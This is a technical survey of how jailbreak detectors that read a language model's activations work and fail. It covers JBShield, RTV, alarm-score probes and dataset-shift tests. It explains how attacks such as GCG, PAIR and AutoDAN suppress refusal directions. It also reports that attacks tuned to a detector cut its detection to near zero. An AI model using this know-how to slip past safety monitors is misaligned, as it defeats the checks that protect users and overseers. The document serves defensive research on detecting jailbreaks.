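In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the activation for each token at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is another list of the same length. Researchers look for directions that track some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful.

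They find one by comparing prompts that differ in that property. One prompt might ask for a text message that looks as if a parcel company sent it, and another for a message that a real parcel company can send its customers. Subtracting the second prompt's activation from the first's removes much of what they share, such as the subject of parcels, and leaves mostly the difference in harm. A single pair also leaves accidental differences in wording, so researchers average over many prompts. The direction at layer l is then

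$$r_l=\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_l^{\text{harmless}}$$

where μ is the average activation of each group. They usually take the activation at the prompt's last token, because the model computes it from the whole prompt.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number would track harm. Detectors often measure how well a new activation lines up with a direction by the cosine of the angle between them, as GradSafe does with gradients. The cosine is −1 when they point in opposite directions.

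### Refusal and harmfulness

The direction from harmless to harmful prompts strongly affects whether a model refuses requests. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) summarises the evidence from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, while removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones but keep their general abilities. Arditi and colleagues also found that GCG suffixes work by suppressing this direction.

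A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so comparing the two groups can't separate the model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) argues that these are distinct inside the model. If that is right, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while a detector could still find the recognition of harm.

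### How JBShield makes its decision

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that the model's activations still represent the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the prompt adds something that makes the model comply. Their detector therefore checks the activations for two directions, one for harm and one for the jailbreak.

To set it up, the operator needs 30 harmless prompts, 30 direct harmful requests and 30 jailbreak prompts from one attack. JBShield pairs each harmful request with a harmless prompt and subtracts the activations to get differences $d_1,\dots,d_{30}$. Instead of averaging them, it finds the direction along which they are largest overall:

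$$v_t=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{30}(d_i\cdot v)^2$$

This is the toxic direction. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ comes from the same calculation with jailbreak prompts minus direct harmful requests.

JBShield pairs jailbreak prompts with direct harmful requests at random. A jailbreak about malware may therefore be paired with a direct request about fraud, and the difference between their activations then includes the change of subject as well as the disguise. The changes of subject vary from pair to pair, so the direction that all the pairs share should still stand out. But it isolates the disguise less cleanly than it would if each jailbreak were paired with the plain version of the same request.

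The detector uses one layer for each direction. For the toxic direction, it uses the layer where the activations of harmful and harmless prompts differ most, as measured by the lowest average cosine similarity. For the jailbreak direction, it compares jailbreaks with direct requests in the same way, separately for each attack.

When a new prompt x arrives, JBShield computes two scores from its activation h(x):

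$$s_t=\cos\big(h(x)-\mu^{\text{harmless}},\,v_t\big),\qquad s_j=\cos\big(h(x)-\mu^{\text{harmful}},\,v_j\big)$$

Each score uses the activation from its own layer. JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds. It sets each threshold to maximize recall minus the false-positive rate on the set-up prompts.

In the two-number example, suppose jailbreak prompts have an average activation of (3, 4). The toxic direction is along (4, 0), and the jailbreak direction is along (3, 4) − (4, 0) = (−1, 4). With both thresholds at 0.5, four invented prompts would score as follows under this rule.

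| Prompt | Activation | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe, asked for plainly | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Parcel message, asked for openly | (4, −1) | 0.97 | −0.97 | No |
| Parcel message, after a program has reworked the request | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 1 | Yes |
| Soup recipe, inside a role-play | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.86 | No |

A direct request should pass JBShield, because it is harmful but not a jailbreak. An operator who also wants to catch direct requests could use only the toxic score, which JBShield already computes.

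### Test results on nine attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The nine attacks included GCG, genetic AutoDAN, PAIR, DrAttack and handwritten jailbreaks from the internet. JBShield's accuracy averaged 95% on equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks. The lowest accuracy was 77%, for PAIR on Llama-3-8B.

This test contained no direct harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often JBShield mistakes one for a jailbreak. The comparison with other detectors is also unreliable. With equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 50%, but the paper reports accuracies of 0% for several detectors, which are probably recall figures.

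JBShield had 30 examples of each attack before the test, and the number of examples matters for some attacks. On Mistral-7B, its F1 against PAIR was 18% with 10 examples, 84% with 20 and 86% with 30. When the examples came from a different attack, accuracy on Mistral-7B was still above 84% in most cases. The clear exception was Puzzler, an attack that gives the model only hints about the request, where F1 fell below 20%.

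Harmless requests in jailbreak style are a harder test of the two-part rule. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a harmless one. JBShield should pass these prompts, which correspond to the last row of the table above. It wrongly flagged 3% of them on Llama-2, 7% on Llama-3 and 9% on Vicuna-7B, but 81% on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. Zhang and colleagues call this a slight decline, which is far too mild. On those two models, the toxic direction evidently responds to AutoDAN's framing as well as to harm.

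There is better evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour. Once JBShield has flagged a prompt, it can add a multiple of the toxic direction to the activations and subtract a multiple of the jailbreak direction. This cut the average success rate of the nine attacks from 61% to 2%. With only one of these changes, the rate was 12% or 13%.

### Harm, disguise or both

Researchers can interpret a direction, which is a list of numbers, by checking which output tokens it makes more likely. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from direct requests favoured words such as "caution" and "warning". When Zhang and colleagues computed a toxic direction from jailbreak prompts instead, the result for GCG and PAIR was nearly the same. They conclude that the model detects the harm in jailbreaks too.

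This is convincing for GCG and PAIR, but less so for some other attacks. With requests encoded in base64, the direction favoured "decode", and with AutoDAN it favoured "character" and "persona" ahead of "caution". For Puzzler, the tokens made no obvious sense. Jailbreak prompts differ from harmless ones in both goal and wording, so subtracting one group from the other mixes these two differences.

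The same problem affects *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, which compares jailbreaks with harmless prompts at every layer. It stacks the activations of N prompts, each with T tokens and d numbers per token, into a three-way array X, and approximates the array as a sum of R simple patterns:

$$X\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r$$

Here $a_r$ has one entry per prompt, $b_r$ one per token position and $c_r$ one per number in the activation. The symbol ∘ means that each entry of the pattern is the product of one entry each from $a_r$, $b_r$ and $c_r$. A small classifier uses each prompt's R numbers, one from each $a_r$, to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

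The two groups were clearly separate in several models, including GPT-J, which has had no safety training, and Mamba, which has a different architecture from most chatbots. Because GPT-J never learned to refuse, the separation there can't be a trace of suppressed refusal. It could come from the harmful subject or the unusual wording, and the comparison doesn't show which.

The paper also tested skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal, using a version of Llama-3.1 with its refusal behaviour removed. Skipping them blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

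### An alarm score between harmless and harmful

*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The training data contains plain requests, as well as harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates. As with WildGuard, the disguised harmless requests make the probe less likely to classify a request as harmful because of the template's wording. The probe outputs an alarm score S between 0 and 1, and a high score means the activations look like those of a harmful request.

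They measured the score on five models released between 2024 and 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 4. To make the jailbreaks, they put 4,000 harmful requests into templates the probe had not been trained on, then checked which of the resulting prompts got a harmful answer.

| Prompts | Average alarm score, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 0.001 to 0.013 |
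| Direct harmful requests | 0.976 to 0.999 |
| Jailbreaks that failed | 0.913 to 0.974 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 0.492 to 0.633 |

The probe scores failed jailbreaks almost the same as direct harmful requests, and successful ones about halfway between harmful and harmless. This qualifies the account in the JBShield paper, because the harm signal survives a successful jailbreak but becomes weaker. The averages for two of the models come from few cases, though. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, only 14 of the jailbreak prompts (0.35%) succeeded.

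Xu and colleagues turned this pattern into a jailbreak detector with the score

$$D=1-\lvert 2S-1\rvert$$

A harmless prompt with S = 0.05 has 2S − 1 = −0.9, so D = 0.1. A successful jailbreak with S = 0.5 has 2S − 1 = 0, so D = 1. A direct request with S = 0.95 has 2S − 1 = 0.9, so D = 0.1, the same as for the harmless prompt. If the operator flags every prompt with D above 0.5, which means an alarm score between 0.25 and 0.75, they catch the jailbreak but miss the direct request.

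To catch both, the operator needs a second rule, such as flagging every prompt with S above 0.75. That rule would also catch most failed jailbreaks. A single rule that flagged everything with S above 0.25 would catch the same prompts, but the operator couldn't use it to tell which ones are likely to get past the model's refusal. Neither approach would catch a jailbreak with an alarm score near 0.

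The average would also be near 0.5 if half of the successful jailbreaks scored 0 and half scored 1, but D would then miss them all. The detection results suggest that this didn't happen. On the three models with enough successful jailbreaks to test, D caught 88% of them on average at a false-positive rate of 5%, with harmless requests and failed jailbreaks as the negatives.

### Checking several layers at once

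JBShield did worse when other researchers examined it. Derya and Sunar point out that it needs 30 examples from each attack family and chooses a layer for each family, so the operator must know which attacks to expect. An attack they tuned to JBShield reduced its detection rate on Llama-3-8B to about 0%. Zhang and colleagues had reported no successes when they attacked their own defence on that model, apparently more because their attacks were weak than because the defence was strong.

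Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Like Arditi and colleagues, they use the difference between average harmful and harmless activations as a direction, but they do so at three layers. At each layer, RTV computes the cosine between this direction and the activation of each of the prompt's last five tokens. These 15 cosines form the prompt's fingerprint, f(x).

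RTV then checks whether the fingerprint is normal. From 100 harmless prompts and 100 direct harmful requests, it computes the average fingerprint μ of each group and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the 15 numbers vary and which of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to a group is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because it accounts for which combinations of values are usual. Suppose a fingerprint had two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two numbers usually rise together and in the second point they don't. A prompt with this kind of mismatch between layers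 would stand out even if none of its values was extreme.

RTV computes a prompt's distance to both groups and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold. It therefore flags prompts that resemble neither harmless prompts nor direct harmful requests. The attack prompts tuned to JBShield fit this description. At layer 18 they were between the two groups, much like the alarm scores of successful jailbreaks, and at layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful group.

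Direct harmful requests count as normal for RTV, so flagging one is a false positive. In the test, RTV flagged 3% of direct requests and 7% of harmless prompts.

The table compares the two detectors on Llama-3-8B. The JBShield figures are accuracies from the original paper, while the RTV figures are the share of attack prompts it flagged, so small differences between them mean little.

| Attack | JBShield, with examples of the attack | RTV, with no attack examples |
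|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Template with a random search (SAA) | 100% | 100% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | 99% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |
| Attack tuned to JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

RTV's results on the encoded and translated prompts are impressive because it had never processed any of these attacks. The results also fit its design, since such prompts look like neither ordinary questions nor open requests for harm. On the attack tuned to JBShield, RTV had an AUC of 0.995, but its recall fell from 100% to 81% when Derya and Sunar lowered the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%.

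They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack got a harmful answer past the detector for 7% of requests, compared with 53% for the best attack on JBShield, and its search took 13 times as many steps. RTV did much better than JBShield, but the attacks all used GCG-style suffixes and the researchers were testing their own detector. PAIR is a more immediate problem, because RTV missed 21 of 50 PAIR prompts that nobody had adapted to evade it.

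The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because the prompts used to set up the detector and those used to test it came from the same two collections, and detectors of this kind often do worse on prompts from new sources. All the tests used a single model.

According to Derya and Sunar, HiddenDetect builds a refusal direction from words such as "sorry", measures similarity to it at several layers, and combines the results into one score. ALERT, a 2026 method by Xiao Lin and colleagues, also follows refusal signals through the layers. It amplifies discrepancies inside the model and needs no prompts for calibration. Derya and Sunar consider ALERT the closest existing method to RTV.

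### Attacks that hide harm from the activations

A probe trained only on direct requests is a simple way to test which attacks hide harm. If it flags a jailbreak, the jailbreak's activations must still resemble those of a direct harmful request. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 1,024 direct harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones.

Hazimeh and colleagues used diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks, called mask tokens, in place of the reply and fill in many of them at once over several steps, whereas most chatbots write one token at a time. A diffusion model therefore has activations for every position in the reply before it has written any words. The researchers trained one probe on the average activation of the prompt and another on the average activation of these blank positions.

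The table gives the share of attempts that still got a harmful answer from LLaDA-8B, one of the three models in the study, when a detector blocked the prompts it flagged. DIJA, an attack made for diffusion models, puts mask tokens into the prompt.

| Prompts | No detector | Prompt probe | Reply probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 13.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| PAIR | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
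| ReNeLLM | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| DIJA | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |

All the PAIR and ReNeLLM prompts succeeded without a detector, so the prompt probe must have flagged about 98% of the PAIR prompts and 77% of the ReNeLLM prompts. The difference was much larger on Dream-7B, where 3.3% of PAIR prompts and 88.9% of ReNeLLM prompts succeeded with the prompt probe in place.

ReNeLLM may be harder to detect because it alters the sensitive words, while PAIR still expresses the request in prose. The prompt probe also averages over all tokens, so ReNeLLM's harmless wrapper may dilute the signal from the request, much as ordinary text dilutes the perplexity of a GCG suffix.

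The reply probe helps most with DIJA, where it cut the success rate from 97.1% to 6.3%. Hazimeh and colleagues combine the probes by taking a weighted average of their scores:

$$s(x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{reply}}(x)$$

The weight λ and the threshold were chosen on separate validation prompts. Across nine sets of harmful prompts, the average attack success rate on LLaDA-8B was 63.3% without a detector, 11.3% with the prompt probe and 3.3% with both. The refusal rate for harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. When an attacker running PAIR received the combined score as feedback, 11.1% of requests succeeded within nine rounds.

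The reply probe has no direct equivalent in ordinary chatbots, which have no activations for the reply until they start to write it. The prompt probe does, but its results may not carry over to them. Its success with PAIR also seems to conflict with RTV's failure. Derya and Sunar attribute that failure to PAIR's activations being close to those of harmless prompts. But RTV also passes any prompt that looks like a direct request, so it may instead have missed PAIR prompts that the model clearly represented as harmful. Hazimeh and colleagues' probe would flag those prompts because it detects harm rather than signs of an attack. If this explanation is right, the toxic score that JBShield already computes might catch many of the PAIR prompts that RTV misses.

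## Why probes fail on prompts from new sources

Researchers often train and test a probe on prompts from the same collections. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on others. The probes missed most of the new requests, even though these were all direct requests with no jailbreak applied.

### Direct requests from another collection

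Wang and colleagues used seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took each prompt's activation at the last token and last layer, then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary between two groups of points. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the collections used in training.

In the harder test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the seven models. Dolly is another set of harmless instructions.

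| Harmful training set | HarmBench requests flagged | AdvBench requests flagged | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% | 4.8% to 11.0% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 flagged 29% of HarmBench requests, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version flagged 13%.

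The wording of the collections may explain much of this failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to separate questions from instructions would do very well on those two sets. But it would classify most AdvBench requests as harmless, because they are instructions too.

### Three tests for shortcuts

A feature like this is called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not harm itself. Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in three ways.

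They first replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and doesn't use a language model at all. If the training data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its score for a prompt x is

$$s(x)=\sum_{w} n_w(x)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{harmful})}{p(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

where $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the word w occurs in the prompt, and the probabilities come from word counts in the training data. If "how" were ten times as common in the harmful set as in the harmless one, each "how" would add 2.3 to the score.

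This classifier's accuracy on prompts from familiar collections was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. If counting words is enough to do well on a test, a high score on that test is poor evidence that a probe recognises harm, though this result doesn't prove that probes count words.

In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the sentence pattern and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to change the sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

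This is good evidence that the probes relied on sentence patterns, but the test has a flaw. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose substitutes that look or sound like the original words, which produced odd phrases such as "make a bread". The rewording may have fixed these phrases as well as changing the pattern, so the odd English could have caused some of the false alarms.

The third test used the safe half of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. Alarming words can therefore trigger a probe, but the probes also flagged most of the cleaned requests, which no longer contained such words.

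The choice of layer made little difference. At the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, probes on three models scored 94% to 98% on familiar prompts but flagged 23% to 33% of AdvBench. At the middle layer they flagged 32% to 46%. Results were also similar for versions of the models without safety training. On one model, Wang and colleagues tried two other classifiers in place of the support vector machine, and both misclassified the cleaned requests just as badly.

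The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless prompts. Both benchmarks were already public, so the models may have seen some of the requests in training. Wang and colleagues did not report this test for the cleaned requests, which would have been a better comparison with the probes. Still, the gap between 43% and 96% is large enough to suggest that a model can recognise many requests that a probe on its activations misses.

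### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, which makes it easy for a probe to learn shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, instructions hidden in emails and other material, and ordinary harmless text.

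Fomin used a method called leave-one-dataset-out testing. The researcher trains the detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, the i-th result is

$$\text{result}_i=\text{Metric}\big(f_{\text{trained on all datasets except }D_i},\ D_i\big)$$

Ordinary cross-validation mixes the prompts from all the datasets and holds out a random share, such as a fifth, for testing. This means the detector has already trained on prompts from every dataset in the test.

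Fomin's main probe uses logistic regression, which turns an activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe flags a prompt if the score is at least 0.5.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
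| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation therefore overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. This failure is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, but results varied widely between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench when Fomin left that dataset out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Its accuracy on WildJailbreak, where about nine in ten prompts are harmful, was 78.6%. It wrongly flagged 17.4% of a set of Enron emails, but only 0.4% of Dolly.

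Some datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a probe can often get the label right just by recognising the dataset. For instance, all the Enron emails are harmless, so a probe could learn that text laid out like an email is safe. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the activations, and it was right 89% of the time.

It is tempting to conclude that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, but Fomin's further tests don't support this. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. He trained a classifier on these features and checked how much of its weight each feature kept when he left out a dataset:

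$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset i. A feature with r near 1 is useful whichever datasets are in the training data. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out one particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 lost more than half of their weight when a dataset was left out. Yet removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place.

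Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signals for dataset and harm apparently overlap, so removing the dataset signal also damages the harm signal. None of the seven remedies he tried, including giving small datasets more weight in training, gained more than 0.7 points.

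### Asking the model before reading its activations

If a model can recognise harmful text when asked, a probe might do better by reading the activations after the question. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this prompted probing. The monitoring software puts the text into a template with a question, such as whether the text contains violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no. The probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model answers.

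Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-4o with 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Prompted probes were more accurate than ordinary ones, especially when training data was limited or the test passages differed from the training passages, for example by being in another language. Using the model's yes-or-no answer was a reasonable alternative, but a probe could do much better with enough training data.

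The method needs extra computation because the model has to process the text again inside the template. If the question comes before the text, the model must repeat this for every category of harm. Putting the question after the text lets the model process the text once and then only a short question for each category.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid the second pass. Their software adds a short instruction after the user's message, reads the activation at the instruction's last token, then discards the instruction and lets the model reply as usual. They tested several instructions on three open models with 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time.

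Telling the model to label the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. The gain on Qwen may be small because its AUC was already about 0.94. Telling the model to label the input A or B, without explaining the letters, worked almost as well on Llama and Gemma. On Llama, adding an unrelated fact or a request to read carefully didn't help. Classifying the input seems to matter more for ranking than the words that describe the classes.

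The instruction may help partly by bringing different kinds of malicious prompt closer together in the activations. David and Fomin computed the direction from harmless to malicious prompts separately for each source. On Gemma, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without an instruction, so a direction from one source was of little use for another. An instruction to classify raised the average to 0.90. But Llama's directions already transferred well without an instruction, so this can't fully explain the gain on Llama.

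The choice of labels matters a lot at a strict threshold. The table gives the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B, then recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Dataset left out | No instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.983; 77.7% | 0.984; 36.5% | 0.996; 94.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.809; 24.2% | 0.900; 4.5% | 0.911; 44.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.917; 18.0% | 0.946; 10.5% | 0.961; 42.7% |

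On HarmBench, the meaningless labels raised the AUC by 9 points but cut recall from 24.2% to 4.5%. AUC alone gives little basis for choosing between the two kinds of label. With the meaningful labels, recall roughly doubled on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but the probe still missed more than half of the harmful prompts in each. David and Fomin say that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, but on Llama the meaningful labels had higher recall than the meaningless ones on all nine datasets.

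### How far the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues argue that probes give a false sense of security, while David and Fomin consider them useful but think they need to read the model's activations at a better point. These views differ less than they seem to, because the two groups trained their probes on different data and measured different things.

Training variety appears to account for a large part of the difference. On the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged at most 41.7% of AdvBench, while Fomin's flagged 90.8%. The number of training datasets may matter less than whether one of them resembles the test set. When Fomin left out either AdvBench or HarmBench, the other was still in the training data. When he left out both, their combined recall fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The training data still included thousands of jailbreaks and other attacks, so training on attacks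 was a poor substitute for training on direct requests.

The HarmBench results are harder to compare because the test sets seem to differ. Wang and colleagues' percentages fit a set of 200 requests, probably HarmBench's standard ones. Fomin used 400, which is the number of HarmBench requests that don't come with an image. If he used those, a quarter of his requests were for copyrighted text, and these have little in common with requests for help with a weapon.

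The studies also use different measures. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while David and Fomin mainly report how well the probe ranks prompts. A probe can have a high AUC but low recall, as it did for MTK, and a new source can cause this by shifting the scores. Suppose w·h + b is about 2 for harmful requests in the training data, −0.5 for harmful requests from a new source, and −4 for harmless prompts. The scores are then 0.88, 0.38 and 0.02. The AUC on the new source is 1, but the probe catches none of its harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5, though it would catch all of them at 0.2.

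Similarly, on HarmBench, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 42.8% of requests at a threshold of 0.5. In the later study, a similar probe on that model, with no added instruction, had an AUC of 0.809. But to benefit from the ranking that AUC measures, an operator must choose a suitable threshold before the new requests arrive, and Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets.

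A badly placed threshold probably doesn't explain all the failures that Wang and colleagues found. One of their probes flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. So at least a tenth of the harmless prompts scored above every harmful one, which means the AUC was at most about 0.90. They don't report the AUC, and it may have been far lower.

Some of the loss may be avoidable by reading the activations at a different token. Fomin's main results use activations from the end of the user's message. When he read them just before the start of the reply, recall on HarmBench rose from 42.8% to 65.0% and accuracy on WildJailbreak rose from 78.6% to 85.7%, with no overall increase in false alarms on the harmless datasets. But detection of instructions hidden in emails fell from 71% to 29%. The later position looks better for an operator concerned only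 with what users type.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

A probe can also have trouble with a new attack method even when the harmful requests are familiar. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded which attempts worked on five open models. They trained probes to predict success from the model's activations on the prompt. All the prompts were attempts to get harmful help, so these probes do not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

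When the training data included every method, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and individual results were often worse than guessing. Results were consistently better on Mistral, which had no safety training. In an earlier version of the paper, by Kirch, Field and Casper, a linear probe on Gemma-7B was 93% accurate on known methods and averaged 64% on missing ones.

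Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. That may be right, but a probe could produce a similar result by learning to recognise the jailbreak method. Success rates varied greatly by method. On the Qwen model, for instance, the median was 10%, while the best method succeeded over 60% of the time. A probe that recognised the method could therefore predict success fairly well, just as Fomin's probes might have predicted harm by recognising the dataset. The test on a method left out of training contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so recognising the method would not have helped.

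This makes it risky to rely on such a probe to decide which jailbreaks need attention, because it may be accurate for the jailbreak methods in its training data but close to useless for new ones.

### The same problem without a chatbot's activations

Detectors that don't use a chatbot's activations have similar trouble with new sources. The detector from Qiu and Li, called JDPI, uses a separate, much smaller model that turns a whole text into one vector. They trained this model to place harmful texts close to one another and far from harmless ones. They then grouped the vectors of each class into clusters and stored the centre of each cluster as a prototype, or typical example. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ to the nearest benign one, and computes

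$$p(\text{harmful})=\frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T}+e^{-d_b/T}}$$

The temperature T controls how sharply the score changes with distance. A text that is equally far from both prototypes scores 0.5.

Qiu and Li trained JDPI on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 combinations. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that uses the same vectors.

| Test | False positives | Harmful texts missed |
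|---|---|---|
| JDPI, trained and tested on WildGuardMix | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| JDPI, trained and tested on WildJailbreak | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| JDPI, average of 12 transfers to another dataset | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, average of the same 12 transfers | 47.3% | 16.7% |

JDPI raised fewer false alarms than the classifier on new datasets but missed more harmful prompts. Its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 71.9% compared with 70.3%. The 71.9% overstates how well JDPI handles new sources, because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts. Without the two transfers between them, the average falls to 68%.

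The four datasets also differ in what they label. One contains question-answer pairs, and the label depends on the answer. Another consists of multi-turn attacks that replace words with a cipher. When trained on the cipher dataset, the classifier flagged 72% to 91% of the harmless texts in the others. Some of these errors occur because the task changed as well as the source, but an operator's real traffic may differ from the training data just as much.

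### Testing whether a detector catches both kinds

A detector's recall on a mixed test can hide a failure on one kind of prompt. If a test has 900 jailbreaks and 100 direct requests, a detector that catches 95% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the direct requests has a recall of 86.5%. A fair test has to report the two rates separately, at a single threshold set beforehand. If researchers choose a different threshold for each kind of prompt, the results describe two different detectors, and an operator might not be able to match the recall of either.

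Both the direct requests and the jailbreaks in the test should come from sources not used in training. Leaving out one dataset isn't enough if the training data still includes a closely related one, as with AdvBench and HarmBench. The harmless prompts used to set the threshold should also come from a different source than the harmless prompts in the test, since a new source can change the false-positive rate too.

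The harmless test prompts need to resemble the harmful ones in form. Some should have the sentence patterns of direct requests, like the cleaned prompts but in natural English, and others should be in jailbreak style. Running a word-counting classifier on the same test would also help. If it does as well as the probe, the test is too easy to show that the probe recognises harm.

Fomin's comparison with other detectors meets some of these conditions. It uses fixed thresholds, separates the two kinds of prompt, and leaves each test's dataset out of the probe's training data, but it contains few harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector flagged. PromptGuard 2 is the successor to the attack classifier that flagged every harmless counterpart in the test of six filters.

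| Detector | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 3.0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to judge the prompt | 85.8 | 60.0 | 4.4 |
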